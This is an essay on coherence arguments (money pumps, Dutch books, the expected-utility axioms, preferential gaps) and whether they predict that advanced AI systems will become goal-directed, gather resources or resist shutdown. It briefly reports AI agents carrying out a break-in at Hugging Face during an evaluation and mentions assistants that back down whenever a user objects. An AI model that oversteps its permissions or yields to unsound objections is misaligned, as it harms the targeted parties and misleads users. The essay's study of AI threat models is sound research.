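Consistency is also a low standard. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, point out that a random collection of unrelated attitudes can avoid incoherence without being positively coherent. For example, the beliefs that eels have backbones and that Tuesday is bin day don't conflict, but neither supports the other.

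### Responding to a conflict

Logic alone doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict between beliefs. Gilbert Harman made this point in *Change in View* (1986), where he distinguished logic, which concerns what follows from what, from reasoning, which is changing one's beliefs. Suppose you believe that the lights are on whenever the shop is open, and that the shop is open now. It follows that the lights are on. If you walk past and the windows are dark, you should give up one of those two beliefs instead of concluding that the lights are on, but logic doesn't determine which. Harman also denied that we should believe everything that follows from our beliefs, since most of it would be useless clutter.

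Lewis's case supports this view. His three beliefs about Princeton were inconsistent, so at least one was false, but he could have restored consistency by giving up any one of them. He gave up two, keeping the belief that the street and the railway are parallel, and came to think that both run roughly northeast–southwest.

Egan thinks that a good response is to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the one with less support, though he knows of no general theory of how to do this well. The historian can reasonably keep all her beliefs. She can admit that they conflict, explain why she has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, and avoid arguments that rely on too many of them at once. But if a reader tells her that a mill closes in 1871 in chapter two and in 1874 in chapter nine, she should go back to her sources and try to fix the conflict, because it is between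 two beliefs rather than among 301.

How a thinker responds when someone points out an inconsistency is the best single sign of whether it comes from bad reasoning. Everyone has conflicts they haven't noticed, and a thinker who then deals with one sensibly has probably just never compared the two beliefs. It is worse to see the conflict and keep relying on both beliefs, or to invent a story to explain it away.

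An assistant can't compare answers from separate conversations, so a fair test of whether it recognises a contradiction has to show it both answers. Even then, a changed answer doesn't prove that it recognised the conflict, because some assistants may back down whenever a user objects, whether or not the objection is sound. A researcher can check for this by also accusing the assistant of a contradiction that doesn't exist. If it said only that a bridge opened in 1932, but apologises when told it also said 1937, its apologies are poor evidence that it can recognise a real contradiction.

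## Money pumps and Dutch books, premise by premise

When two beliefs conflict, at least one of them is false. Preferences aren't true or false, so we need another reason to call a conflict between them a fault. The usual reason is that someone with incoherent preferences will accept a series of trades that each look good to them and end up with less than they started with. A parallel argument about credences uses bets instead of trades. Philosophers call these coherence arguments, and both need more premises than people usually state.

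### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of coherent preferences in the 1940s. In the table, ≻ again means "is preferred to", and X ≿ Y means the agent prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1.

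| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | The agent can rank any two options, if only as equals |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides doesn't change the ranking |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q | A good enough chance of the best option beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance doesn't |

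Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest recent defence of these axioms, and it also gives examples of people who break them. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and isn't indifferent between them either, breaks completeness. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste, and can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes, may break transitivity by being indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, yet preferring three to one.

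Independence is easier to violate than it looks. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over an even chance of three million, but would take a one-in-three chance of three million over a two-in-three chance of one million. These choices violate independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for the sake of the second bar.

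Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries X and Y,

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o u(o)\,p_Y(o)$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability that X gives to the outcome o. The sums are expected utilities, so the agent ranks lotteries as if it were comparing their average utility. To see where the numbers come from, suppose a woman likes tea best and cocoa least, and is indifferent between a certain cup of coffee and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of cocoa. If we give tea the number 1 and cocoa 0, coffee gets 0.7. She should then prefer coffee to an even chance of tea or cocoa, because 0.7 is more than 0.5.

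The theorem doesn't give anyone a reason to obey the axioms, and it isn't evidence that anyone does. It also isn't about losing money, so the claim that violating the axioms loses money needs a separate argument.

### Losing money on drinks and on rain

Suppose the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea is holding a cup of tea. A trader offers to swap it for cocoa if she pays a penny, and she accepts because she prefers cocoa to tea. For another penny she swaps the cocoa for coffee, and for a third she swaps the coffee for tea. She now has the tea she started with and three fewer pennies, and the trader can start again.

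Preferences like these needn't be silly. Gustafsson retells a story from the 1950s about an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by money when they are further apart, so she prefers the first job to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The dean knows this and takes a $20 bribe from her for each change of contract.

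A Dutch book does the same to credences. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. He values a bet that pays $100 if it rains at 0.6 × $100 = $60, and he values a bet that pays $100 if it stays dry at $60 too. A bookmaker sells him both for $120. Exactly one bet pays out, so he gets $100 back and loses $20 whatever the weather. If his credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two bets from him for $80 and collect $100. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the two bets cost $100 together, and he breaks even.

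He could notice the trap and refuse the second bet. He would avoid the loss, but his credences would still be incoherent, since he can refuse only by declining to act on one of them.

Dutch books tell us nothing about what anyone should want. A forecaster with flawless credences can still have cyclic preferences.

### Ways out of the pump

The trader succeeds only because the tea drinker pays for every swap she prefers, cares about nothing except drinks and pennies, and treats each offer as if it were the last. She also has no plan, or doesn't stick to one. Philosophers have questioned each of these premises.

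She might refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to give up something for it. The payment doesn't have to be money, and if a penny is too much, the trader can ask for a small chance of a penny. This seems right, because someone who would give up nothing to get cocoa instead of tea hardly prefers it. Another objection is that she will probably never meet such a trader. Gustafsson replies that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet, so one possible situation is enough to show that she is irrational.

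She might also refuse the last swap because she once had the tea for nothing, counting "tea I needn't have paid for" as a different and worse outcome than ordinary tea at a penny. The same splitting of options would excuse Herb the investor. Gustafsson restricts it much as Broome did, and argues that rationality requires us to be indifferent between these two outcomes. The free tea is gone by the last offer, and letting it affect her choice is like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it.

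The economist Mark Machina described a mother for whom the past does seem to matter. She has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants her to have the treat, although she was indifferent between the children beforehand. Gustafsson says that the mother cares about fairness, and that winning the treat fairly is a different outcome from being given it unfairly. That is plausible, but it leaves a lot to judgement. On his view, the past counts when it makes an outcome unfair, but not when it makes the outcome a bad bargain. That distinction isn't in any of the axioms, and Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory.

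Foresight is a better defence. Suppose only the last swap costs a penny, and the drinker knows all three offers in advance. She can reason backwards. At the third offer she would pay a penny to turn coffee into tea, so accepting the second offer means ending up with tea minus a penny. She would rather keep the cocoa, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between cocoa and tea. She takes the cocoa, refuses the second offer and has paid nothing.

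Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a series of offers that catches her anyway. She again starts with tea, and the trader stops as soon as she accepts anything:

1. Pay a penny and keep the tea.
2. Swap the tea for coffee.
3. Swap the tea for cocoa.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her tea for free. But she can foresee that she would take the cocoa at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between coffee and cocoa, and she would take the coffee. So the first offer is a choice between having coffee and having tea with a penny less. Because she looks ahead, she pays the penny as long as it matters less to her than the difference between tea and coffee. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of such offers can make her pay more than a million dollars, provided that small sums don't break the cycle in her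 preferences.

Older money pumps against people with foresight were vulnerable because they required the drinker to trust herself to act rationally even at stages she could reach only by acting irrationally. In this pump, the choice her reasoning recommends ends the series of offers, so the argument can assume much less.

Her remaining option is to plan at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson argues that if she still prefers the cocoa, all things considered, when it is offered, then refusing it goes against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preferences so that she now prefers the tea, she no longer has the cyclic preferences that the argument is meant to rule out. And if the plan makes her unable to accept the cocoa, she has used an option that wasn't in the original problem.

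The resolute drinker keeps her tea and her penny, which is why the philosopher David Gauthier thought sticking to such a plan could serve a person's ends. Gustafsson replies that by the last offer it no longer matters how she would have fared without the plan, because she only has to choose between tea and cocoa. For cyclic preferences, Gustafsson's argument seems stronger. Her preferences are a poor guide to action if she has to override them to avoid paying for something she already owns.

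*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson treats agents as if they couldn't remember anything. His assumption, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is slightly different. The drinker may remember every offer, but offers she can no longer take up mustn't affect which remaining options it is rational to choose. This assumption does little harm when the agent's preferences are cyclic, but it is much more doubtful when the agent can't rank its options.

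### Options the agent can't rank

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The egg's owner may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to one of them may well not change that. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two jars that each hold ten dollar bills, the extra dollar would decide the choice. This kind of lack of preference is called a preferential gap, and anyone who has one violates completeness.

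The simplest pump for a gap has two steps. She holds the egg (A) and swaps it for the album (B), which she doesn't disprefer. She then swaps the album for the egg minus one dollar (A⁻), which she doesn't disprefer to the album either:

$$A \succ A^-, \qquad \text{but she can rank neither } A \text{ nor } A^- \text{ against } B$$

She has paid a dollar for an egg that she already had, but she could have kept the egg, or stopped at the album, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the trader may just end up with an egg in place of an album.

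He uses it as a step towards a stronger pump. Swapping twice and losing a dollar is irrational, he argues, so if her preferences are rational, one of the two swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then she can no longer have the egg without losing a dollar, and she doesn't prefer the album to what she gets, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person happens to do later. So it is irrational for her to give up the egg for a later choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar, even if she would have kept the album.

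With that rule of precaution, Gustafsson can force her to pay. She holds the egg, and the trader again stops as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. By precaution, she should take the album at the third, because going on might leave her with the album minus $1 and can't get her anything she prefers to the album. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might choose either. So she should pay $1 at the first offer, because refusing might cost her $2 and can't get her anything she prefers. She pays, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

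### Refusing anything worse than what one has turned down

Thornley proposes a policy that defeats both pumps, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. In the two-step pump, an owner who has given up the egg for the album won't then accept the egg minus a dollar. In the longer one, if she has refused the album at no charge, she won't later pay a dollar for it, and if she has refused to keep the egg for $1, she won't keep it for $2. So she can safely refuse the first offer.

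The policy would be no use if she had to act against her preferences to follow it. Thornley proves that she never has to, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. Since she looked ahead, at least one of these isn't worse than A to her. If the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, but she prefers B to C, then C must also be worse than A. That contradicts the fact that at least one of the two isn't worse than A.

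Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, on which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, and he finds nothing irrational in abandoning the plan. At the fourth offer, the owner's only reason for ruling out the album minus a dollar was that she could have had the album for nothing, an option she no longer has.

Thornley can accept that, because the agent only has to follow the policy and know that it will, whether or not rationality requires it to. If the owner is certain that she would refuse to buy back the egg at a dollar's loss, she risks nothing by swapping it for the album. It is hard to believe that a later choice she will never make makes the swap irrational. The pump against preferential gaps is therefore much weaker than the pump against cycles.

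The policy has drawbacks. The agent needs a record of what it has turned down, and its choices depend on that record as well as on its options and preferences. A language model couldn't apply the policy from one conversation to the next unless someone supplied the record.

Thornley's policy can also miss free gains, a complaint he makes about John Wentworth's rival policy, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. Suppose the trader offers to swap the egg for the album and then, if the owner accepts, the album for the egg plus a dollar. Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. But Thornley's policy, as he words it, doesn't require the agent to make that swap either, because the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. The policy needs a further rule against choosing a plan when a better one is available. Missing a gain is less serious than being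 exploited, and Gustafsson doesn't treat it as proof of irrationality. Someone who faced an endless series of improving offers, and would lose everything by accepting them all, would have to miss some gain whatever they did.

A more awkward problem arises for anyone who tries to infer the agent's preferences from its choices. Suppose two copies of an agent have the same gap in their preferences but separate histories. One takes the album over the egg, and the other takes the egg minus a dollar over the album. No single complete and transitive ranking fits both choices, so a researcher who pooled them would record an incoherence, even though neither copy has done anything it would regard as a mistake.

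### Yudkowsky's objection

Thornley was writing against a claim that had been common in AI safety for about fifteen years. The claim was that there are theorems showing that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

He went through the theorems that people cite and found none that shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve domination, and the Dutch book results constrain only credences. The complete class theorem, a result about choosing actions based on observations, does connect avoiding domination with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

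Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had long argued from coherence, replied in the comments that he would supply the missing parts. For transitivity, he offered the cycle in which the agent pays a penny for each trade. For completeness, he said that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped his money pump, and the agent wouldn't object because it had no preference. He concluded that adding these arguments to the complete class theorem gave at least one coherence theorem.

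Thornley replied that the agent can object by following his policy. He is right about this, because having no preference between two goods doesn't commit anyone to accepting every swap between them.

His other reply was that Yudkowsky had confused transitivity with acyclicity, which forbids only loops in which every step is a strict preference. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single lump of sugar breaks transitivity, but two of her three attitudes are indifference, so she has no such loop and the penny pump doesn't work on her.

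Thornley is right about this too, though it matters less. Gustafsson has arguments that also rule out loops in which only one step is a strict preference and the others may be indifference. These arguments require an extra premise, for example that if you are indifferent between two things and one is made slightly worse, you will prefer the other, but they don't require completeness. If completeness also holds, transitivity follows. Someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, can't prefer Z to X without forming such a loop. Since completeness requires her to rank X and Z, she must rank X at least as high as Z. So Yudkowsky could repair his argument about transitivity, but only if he first establishes completeness.

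Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means. The AI researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem about an agent that can always name the price it would pay to move from one state of the world to another. If nobody can money-pump the agent, its preferences are transitive in a certain sense. Shah himself said that assuming the agent can always name a price also assumes that it has no preferential gaps. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it shows only that the agent's preferences are acyclic, not that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd.

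Yudkowsky also complained that a rock escapes the complete class theorem because it has no preferences to put in order, and he asked for an example of a powerful agent that escapes it without being dominated. Thornley described an agent that prefers A to A⁻ but cannot rank either against B. This example shows that such an agent is possible, which is all Thornley's argument needed, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

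### What is required and what will happen

Gustafsson concludes that agents are rationally required to obey the axioms, while the AI safety writers whom Thornley criticises conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will obey them. Thornley points out that these conclusions need different premises.

Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which an agent would be exploited, however unlikely. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Anyone predicting that a system will lose its cyclic preferences would have to show that such effects are likely, or find some other reason to expect the change. A system that sticks to its plans will keep its money, even if it is irrational by Gustafsson's standards.

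Decision-Tree Separability changes in the same way. Gustafsson uses it as a principle about which choices are rational. To predict behavior, we would have to assume that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they can no longer reach, which is false of any system that follows Thornley's policy. Someone could therefore accept every step of Gustafsson's book and still have no reason to expect an AI system to fill its preferential gaps. The prediction could also come true if training removed such gaps, even though the money-pump argument against them fails.

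## Whether coherence arguments predict how AI systems behave

The prediction that advanced AI systems will obey the axioms began with thinking about machines that rewrite themselves. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that such systems will all converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In a talk published on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he added that whatever a system's starting point, such as a neural network or a theorem prover, self-improvement would remove its irrationalities and anything else that exposes it to loss, until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. Omohundro (2008) later wrote that trying to stop systems from improving themselves probably wouldn't work.

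Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019) explains how incoherent decisions waste resources. In one example, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible spends $1 million to save one patient while turning down a treatment that would save others for $10,000 each. The same money could have saved 100 people. To rule out such mistakes, he has to put the same price on a life throughout the hospital, which means acting as if he had a utility function.

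We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A system whose preferences break the axioms will, in some series of choices, give up something it values and get nothing for it.
2. Capable systems avoid such losses, because they or their makers remove whatever causes them, or because competitors without the fault replace them.
3. So the preferences of capable systems satisfy the axioms.
4. A system whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
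5. So capable systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

The fourth step is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. "As if" means the system needn't contain any numbers or do any arithmetic. The disputes are about the first two steps and how much we can learn from the conclusion.

Yudkowsky has also made the more cautious argument that a sufficiently optimised system will appear coherent to humans, because a system much cleverer than us could find and fix any exploitable flaw that we could find. He gave a 75% chance that an AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have been optimised that strongly.

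### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion is true of every system, so it tells us nothing about any of them. Take any system you like, and let $h^*$ be the complete history of the world that results, including everything the system does. Then define its utility function as

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{for every other history} \end{cases}$$

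The system has achieved the highest possible utility, whatever it did. Shah's example is a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. If it breaks down at noon, that breakdown was part of $h^*$, so the robot still achieves maximum utility. By contrast, a robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible might be dangerous, since it would have a reason to guard its power supply.

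To cover what the system would have done in other circumstances, we can score its actions one at a time. It gets a point whenever it does what it is in fact disposed to do, given everything that has happened so far. (If the system can be destroyed, the points must stop for good the first time it does anything else. Otherwise it could score more by breaking the pattern once to save itself and then carrying on for longer.)

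The tea drinker who paid three pennies to get back to her own cup is also coherent if she wanted to make exactly those swaps. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. Shah's construction takes the splitting of options that excused Herb the investor to its limit, where every option is a whole history.

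Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten possible outcomes form 45 pairs, so a complete record of how a system chooses between them would need 45 entries. If its choices are transitive, a single ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over the outcomes, but if the system satisfies all the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe its choices among them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are, so it is hard to see how it could show, without further assumptions, that an AI system will gather resources or resist being switched off.

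He thought people were likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, and he wasn't arguing that AI systems will be harmless. He also agreed that nobody would deliberately build a brilliant machine that only twitches. But these are predictions about what people will build, and they don't follow from the axioms. Assuming that a system cares about outcomes already assumes that it has goals, and he pointed out that Omohundro does this.

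### Whether there is still a pressure

Ronny Fernandez accepted the construction but thought the robot's utility function was useless for prediction, because we can write it down only after we know what the robot does. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the robot at least as accurately as a far longer one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one that scores 1. With a chess program, however, assuming that it is trying to win is a much easier way to predict its moves than working through its code by hand.

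Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility function. He expected most systems more intelligent than humans to be goal-directed in this sense.

This definition explains well why the twitching robot doesn't count, but it is less useful for predicting behavior. Shah replied that many people's best theory of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. Fernandez can answer that the danger depends on how powerful a goal-seeker the best theory describes, which is why mice aren't dangerous either. A harder problem is that we can't tell whether a new design fits the definition without knowing how it behaves, which is what we were hoping to predict.

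Grace made two other replies. The first is that Shah's argument is about what is possible, while a forecast is about what is likely. Coherence could make some behaviour much rarer without ruling any out.

Her second reply is that a system's coherence also depends on what is going on inside it, not just on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

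She gives a similar example with an AI assistant. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, for a membership that allows less. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted this sequence of deals. But if it really wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

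According to Grace, pressure toward coherence can act in three ways: the system may reform itself, its makers may select for coherence, or coherent systems may outcompete the others. She also expects the resulting system to look more goal-directed. A system that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to develop a preference for some elaborate sequence of trades that matches its past behaviour. Once it stops undoing its own work, it will have more effect on the world. She offers these as plausible guesses. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and humans still break the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years.

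Richard Ngo raised the more basic difficulty that nobody has explained what coherence means for a real agent. The theorem covers preferences between lotteries with known probabilities at a single moment. A real agent acts over time, knows only some of the probabilities, and makes only a few of the choices that would test its coherence.

Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if her preferences are about where she is, but if they are about whole journeys, she may simply like round trips. Limiting preferences to states of the world rules out sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years, because no snapshot of the world would show whether this had happened. Allowing preferences about whole journeys, however, makes any behaviour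 count as coherent. Even when preferences are limited to states, no behaviour is strictly incoherent, because nobody is ever in quite the same state twice: the traveller comes back older and with new memories.

Grace's appeal to inner preferences may not avoid this problem because, as Ngo pointed out, she ends up defining such preferences by what the system tends to do. He compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. Such a score might help a hospital decide whom to treat first, but nobody could use it to design an artificial liver.

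We can solve part of this difficulty by counting two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes the system, such as its training or its owner's decisions, would treat them differently. No such process is affected by the exact order of a robot's random twitches, so a utility function can no longer reward one order and not the others. The prediction then has content, but most of it comes from facts about what those processes reward. Grace seems right that there is some pressure towards coherence. Ngo's objection still matters, because without knowing a system's preferences, we can't tell whether the pressure applies to it or in which direction it pushes.

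### Where Bales finds the argument fails

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Bales (2023) gives the most systematic assessment of the argument. He considers AI systems with abilities at least roughly comparable to those of humans, and he rejects the argument's first two steps and the claim that its conclusion is informative.

The first step fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose a system would never accept any risk of disaster, however small, for the sake of a better result. If it faces a 10% risk of disaster, it will pay a penny to remove it. It will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, or of one in a billion. This may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, since the penny might prevent a disaster. Bales thinks a very capable system could behave like this, for example if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.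 One could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption, and he finds the second option worth taking seriously. (He disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that its pump does work when the aim is to model behaviour, but he doesn't argue the point in detail.)

The second step depends on developers working on AI systems until none remains exploitable. Bales doubts this, and first points to company boards, which also face strong pressure to decide well. Boards usually vote by majority. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle even though no member's do. Companies keep voting this way, so either the cycles do them little harm or majority voting has advantages that make up for it. He admits that this comparison isn't decisive. Developers can retrain a model, which companies can't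 do with their directors.

He has stronger arguments about whether coherence is worth having. Immunity to money pumps is valuable only if someone is likely to try one. The exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. A coherent system can still lose to a fraudster who lies to it or an investor who knows more about the market, and such methods may work just as well for an adversary as a money pump.

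Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could use to teach it something else, such as how the stock market works. Computing expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is intractable, because the computation quickly exceeds what any realistic computer can do. A system can instead use a cruder description, which loses detail, or approximations, which satisfy the axioms only roughly.

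The most surprising drawback of coherence that Bales identifies arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to remove one of these, and it might make the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though its builder ranks A lower. A system with cyclic preferences may therefore have a reason not to give its successor coherent ones.

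Bales agrees with Shah about how informative the conclusion is. We learn something from it only if we can limit which utility functions a system might have, perhaps by studying current training methods or by arguing that simple functions are more likely. But if we know that much about a system's goals, we may learn more from the goals than from the mathematics.

He thinks a weaker claim is still true, that pressure will push capable systems towards approximating agents that nobody can exploit, especially in situations they often meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. This is reasonable, and it makes the prediction depend on the situation. For example, a system could become consistent in its choices about money while its opinions about poetry remain inconsistent.

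### Which thing is the agent

To apply even this weaker claim to a chat assistant, we have to decide what should be coherent. It could be the trained model, a single conversation, or the model with its tools and memory.

The trained model by itself is hard to money-pump because it owns nothing. Suppose a trader offers it the tea drinker's three swaps, each for a penny and in a separate conversation. The model has no pennies to pay with, and no cup carries over from one conversation to the next. Bales describes something similar in democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and a third Z to X. A country can lose money this way because all three governments spend from the same treasury, but separate conversations usually have no shared funds.

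Coherence arguments apply better to a single conversation. If a user gives the assistant a budget and asks it to trade, it can lose money, though only until the conversation ends. It also has the earlier trades in its context, so it could notice that it is back where it started.

The argument applies best to a model that keeps notes and controls something of value. Suppose a firm lets an assistant choose its supplier each month, and changing supplier costs £200. The assistant prefers the second supplier to the first because it is cheaper, the third to the second because it delivers faster, and the first to the third because its goods are better. After three changes, the firm is back with its original supplier and has spent £600.

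But the firm, not the assistant, has lost the money, and the firm will want to fix this whether or not the assistant has preferences. Grace illustrates this with a perfectly coherent system. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, you and it together could have done better. The problem is the mismatch between its preferences and yours. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) therefore questions whether coherence gives makers any motive beyond wanting a system whose preferences match their own.

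### Whether anyone offers the trades

Most conversations with an assistant contain nothing like a money pump. When people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, no one loses anything if the assistant ranks options inconsistently. The assistant that gave two users different answers about being switched off had no chance to pay for either outcome.

A public model is easier for an adversary to study than a person is, because the adversary can give it the same choice thousands of times. Bales mentions that access to a system's code might also make exploitation easier. Still, someone who wants an undeserved refund from a shop's AI assistant will probably do better by lying about a broken kettle than by leading it through a cycle of swaps.

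Losses can also arise without a trader. An assistant working on a large program might change a file from one layout to a second, then to a third, and then back to the first, because each new layout seems better than the last. This wastes time and computing power. Such losses become more likely as assistants work alone for longer.

### Whether training punishes the losses

Yudkowsky answers Shah with an argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task and the developer's program rewards good results. If the program scores the outcome, a system that goes round in circles scores worse than one that doesn't, so training gradually removes the circling. He thinks training would also remove any strange preference for one exact history. He cites the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, as something a system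 that was too incoherent could not have done.

This is a good reply to the twitching robot, but it concedes Shah's main point, because it relies on facts about training rather than on the axioms. It also applies only to behaviour that the training scores. A program that checks whether software runs will penalise an assistant that rewrites the same file until it runs out of time, but not one that has cyclic preferences about drinks. Likewise, a many-step attack is evidence that a system can pursue an outcome without undoing its own work, but not that its other preferences are coherent.

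Contradictions between conversations are particularly easy to miss. If developers score each answer separately, two answers can both earn full marks while contradicting each other. The developers could compare the answers, but they would then be training for consistency because they wanted it, not because inconsistency had made the system perform worse.

Training can also remove a loss without making the preferences coherent. A developer could stop the supplier problem by training the assistant not to return to a supplier it has left. The assistant would still have cyclic preferences, but it could no longer lose £600 by acting on them.

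AI Impacts lists four conditions for an entity to become more coherent without outside help. It must be able to detect the incoherence, the likely loss must be large enough to make it act, the prospect of loss must move it towards coherence, and it must be able to change its own preferences. The third condition need not hold, because an entity that loses money through a series of trades might reason that every trade was an improvement, so the loss must have been good.

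An ordinary deployed model doesn't meet the fourth condition, because using it doesn't change it. It might write itself a note, such as "stay with the first supplier", but the note would affect only the conversations that include it. Grace's first route therefore mostly doesn't apply to such models. Pressure toward coherence has to come from developers or from competition between products, and it will be strongest where incoherence costs customers money or makes tasks fail.

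### What follows for contradictions observed now

The prediction of coherent behaviour applies to strongly optimised systems and, in Bales's weaker form, to situations where incoherence leaves the system worse off. Today's assistants lose nothing by giving two conflicting answers about being switched off, so such a contradiction doesn't refute the prediction. Better evidence against it would be a series of models, each trained harder than the last on long tasks with real budgets, that kept losing money through circular trades at the same rate on such tasks.

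The prediction also doesn't show that a contradiction today is a defect. If future systems do become coherent because incoherence wastes their resources, that would show what they need in order to do well, not that a present-day assistant reasoned badly when it gave two users different answers, or even that it had a preference to reason from. The supplier example does involve a defect, but the evidence for it is the missing £600, which the firm could discover from its accounts without any theorem about rational choice.

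## The argument that next-word predictors must be inconsistent

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected AI systems to become more coherent as they improve. Goldstein argues that language models never can, however much text and computing power go into training them. He argues that the problem arises when a model turns its probabilities into words, because the answers can conflict even if the probabilities are perfectly coherent.

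### Three answers about a bridge

Let A be "the bridge opened in 1932" and B be "the bridge opened in 1937". They can't both be true. In three separate conversations, we ask a model about A, about B, and about "A or B", and it gives these probabilities to its possible answers:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is B true? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 | 0.2 |

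These probabilities are consistent, because A and B exclude each other and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the other two. But under greedy selection, the model denies that the bridge opened in 1932, denies that it opened in 1937, and affirms that it opened in one of those years. If the model instead draws each answer at random, the three answers still conflict about 54% of the time.

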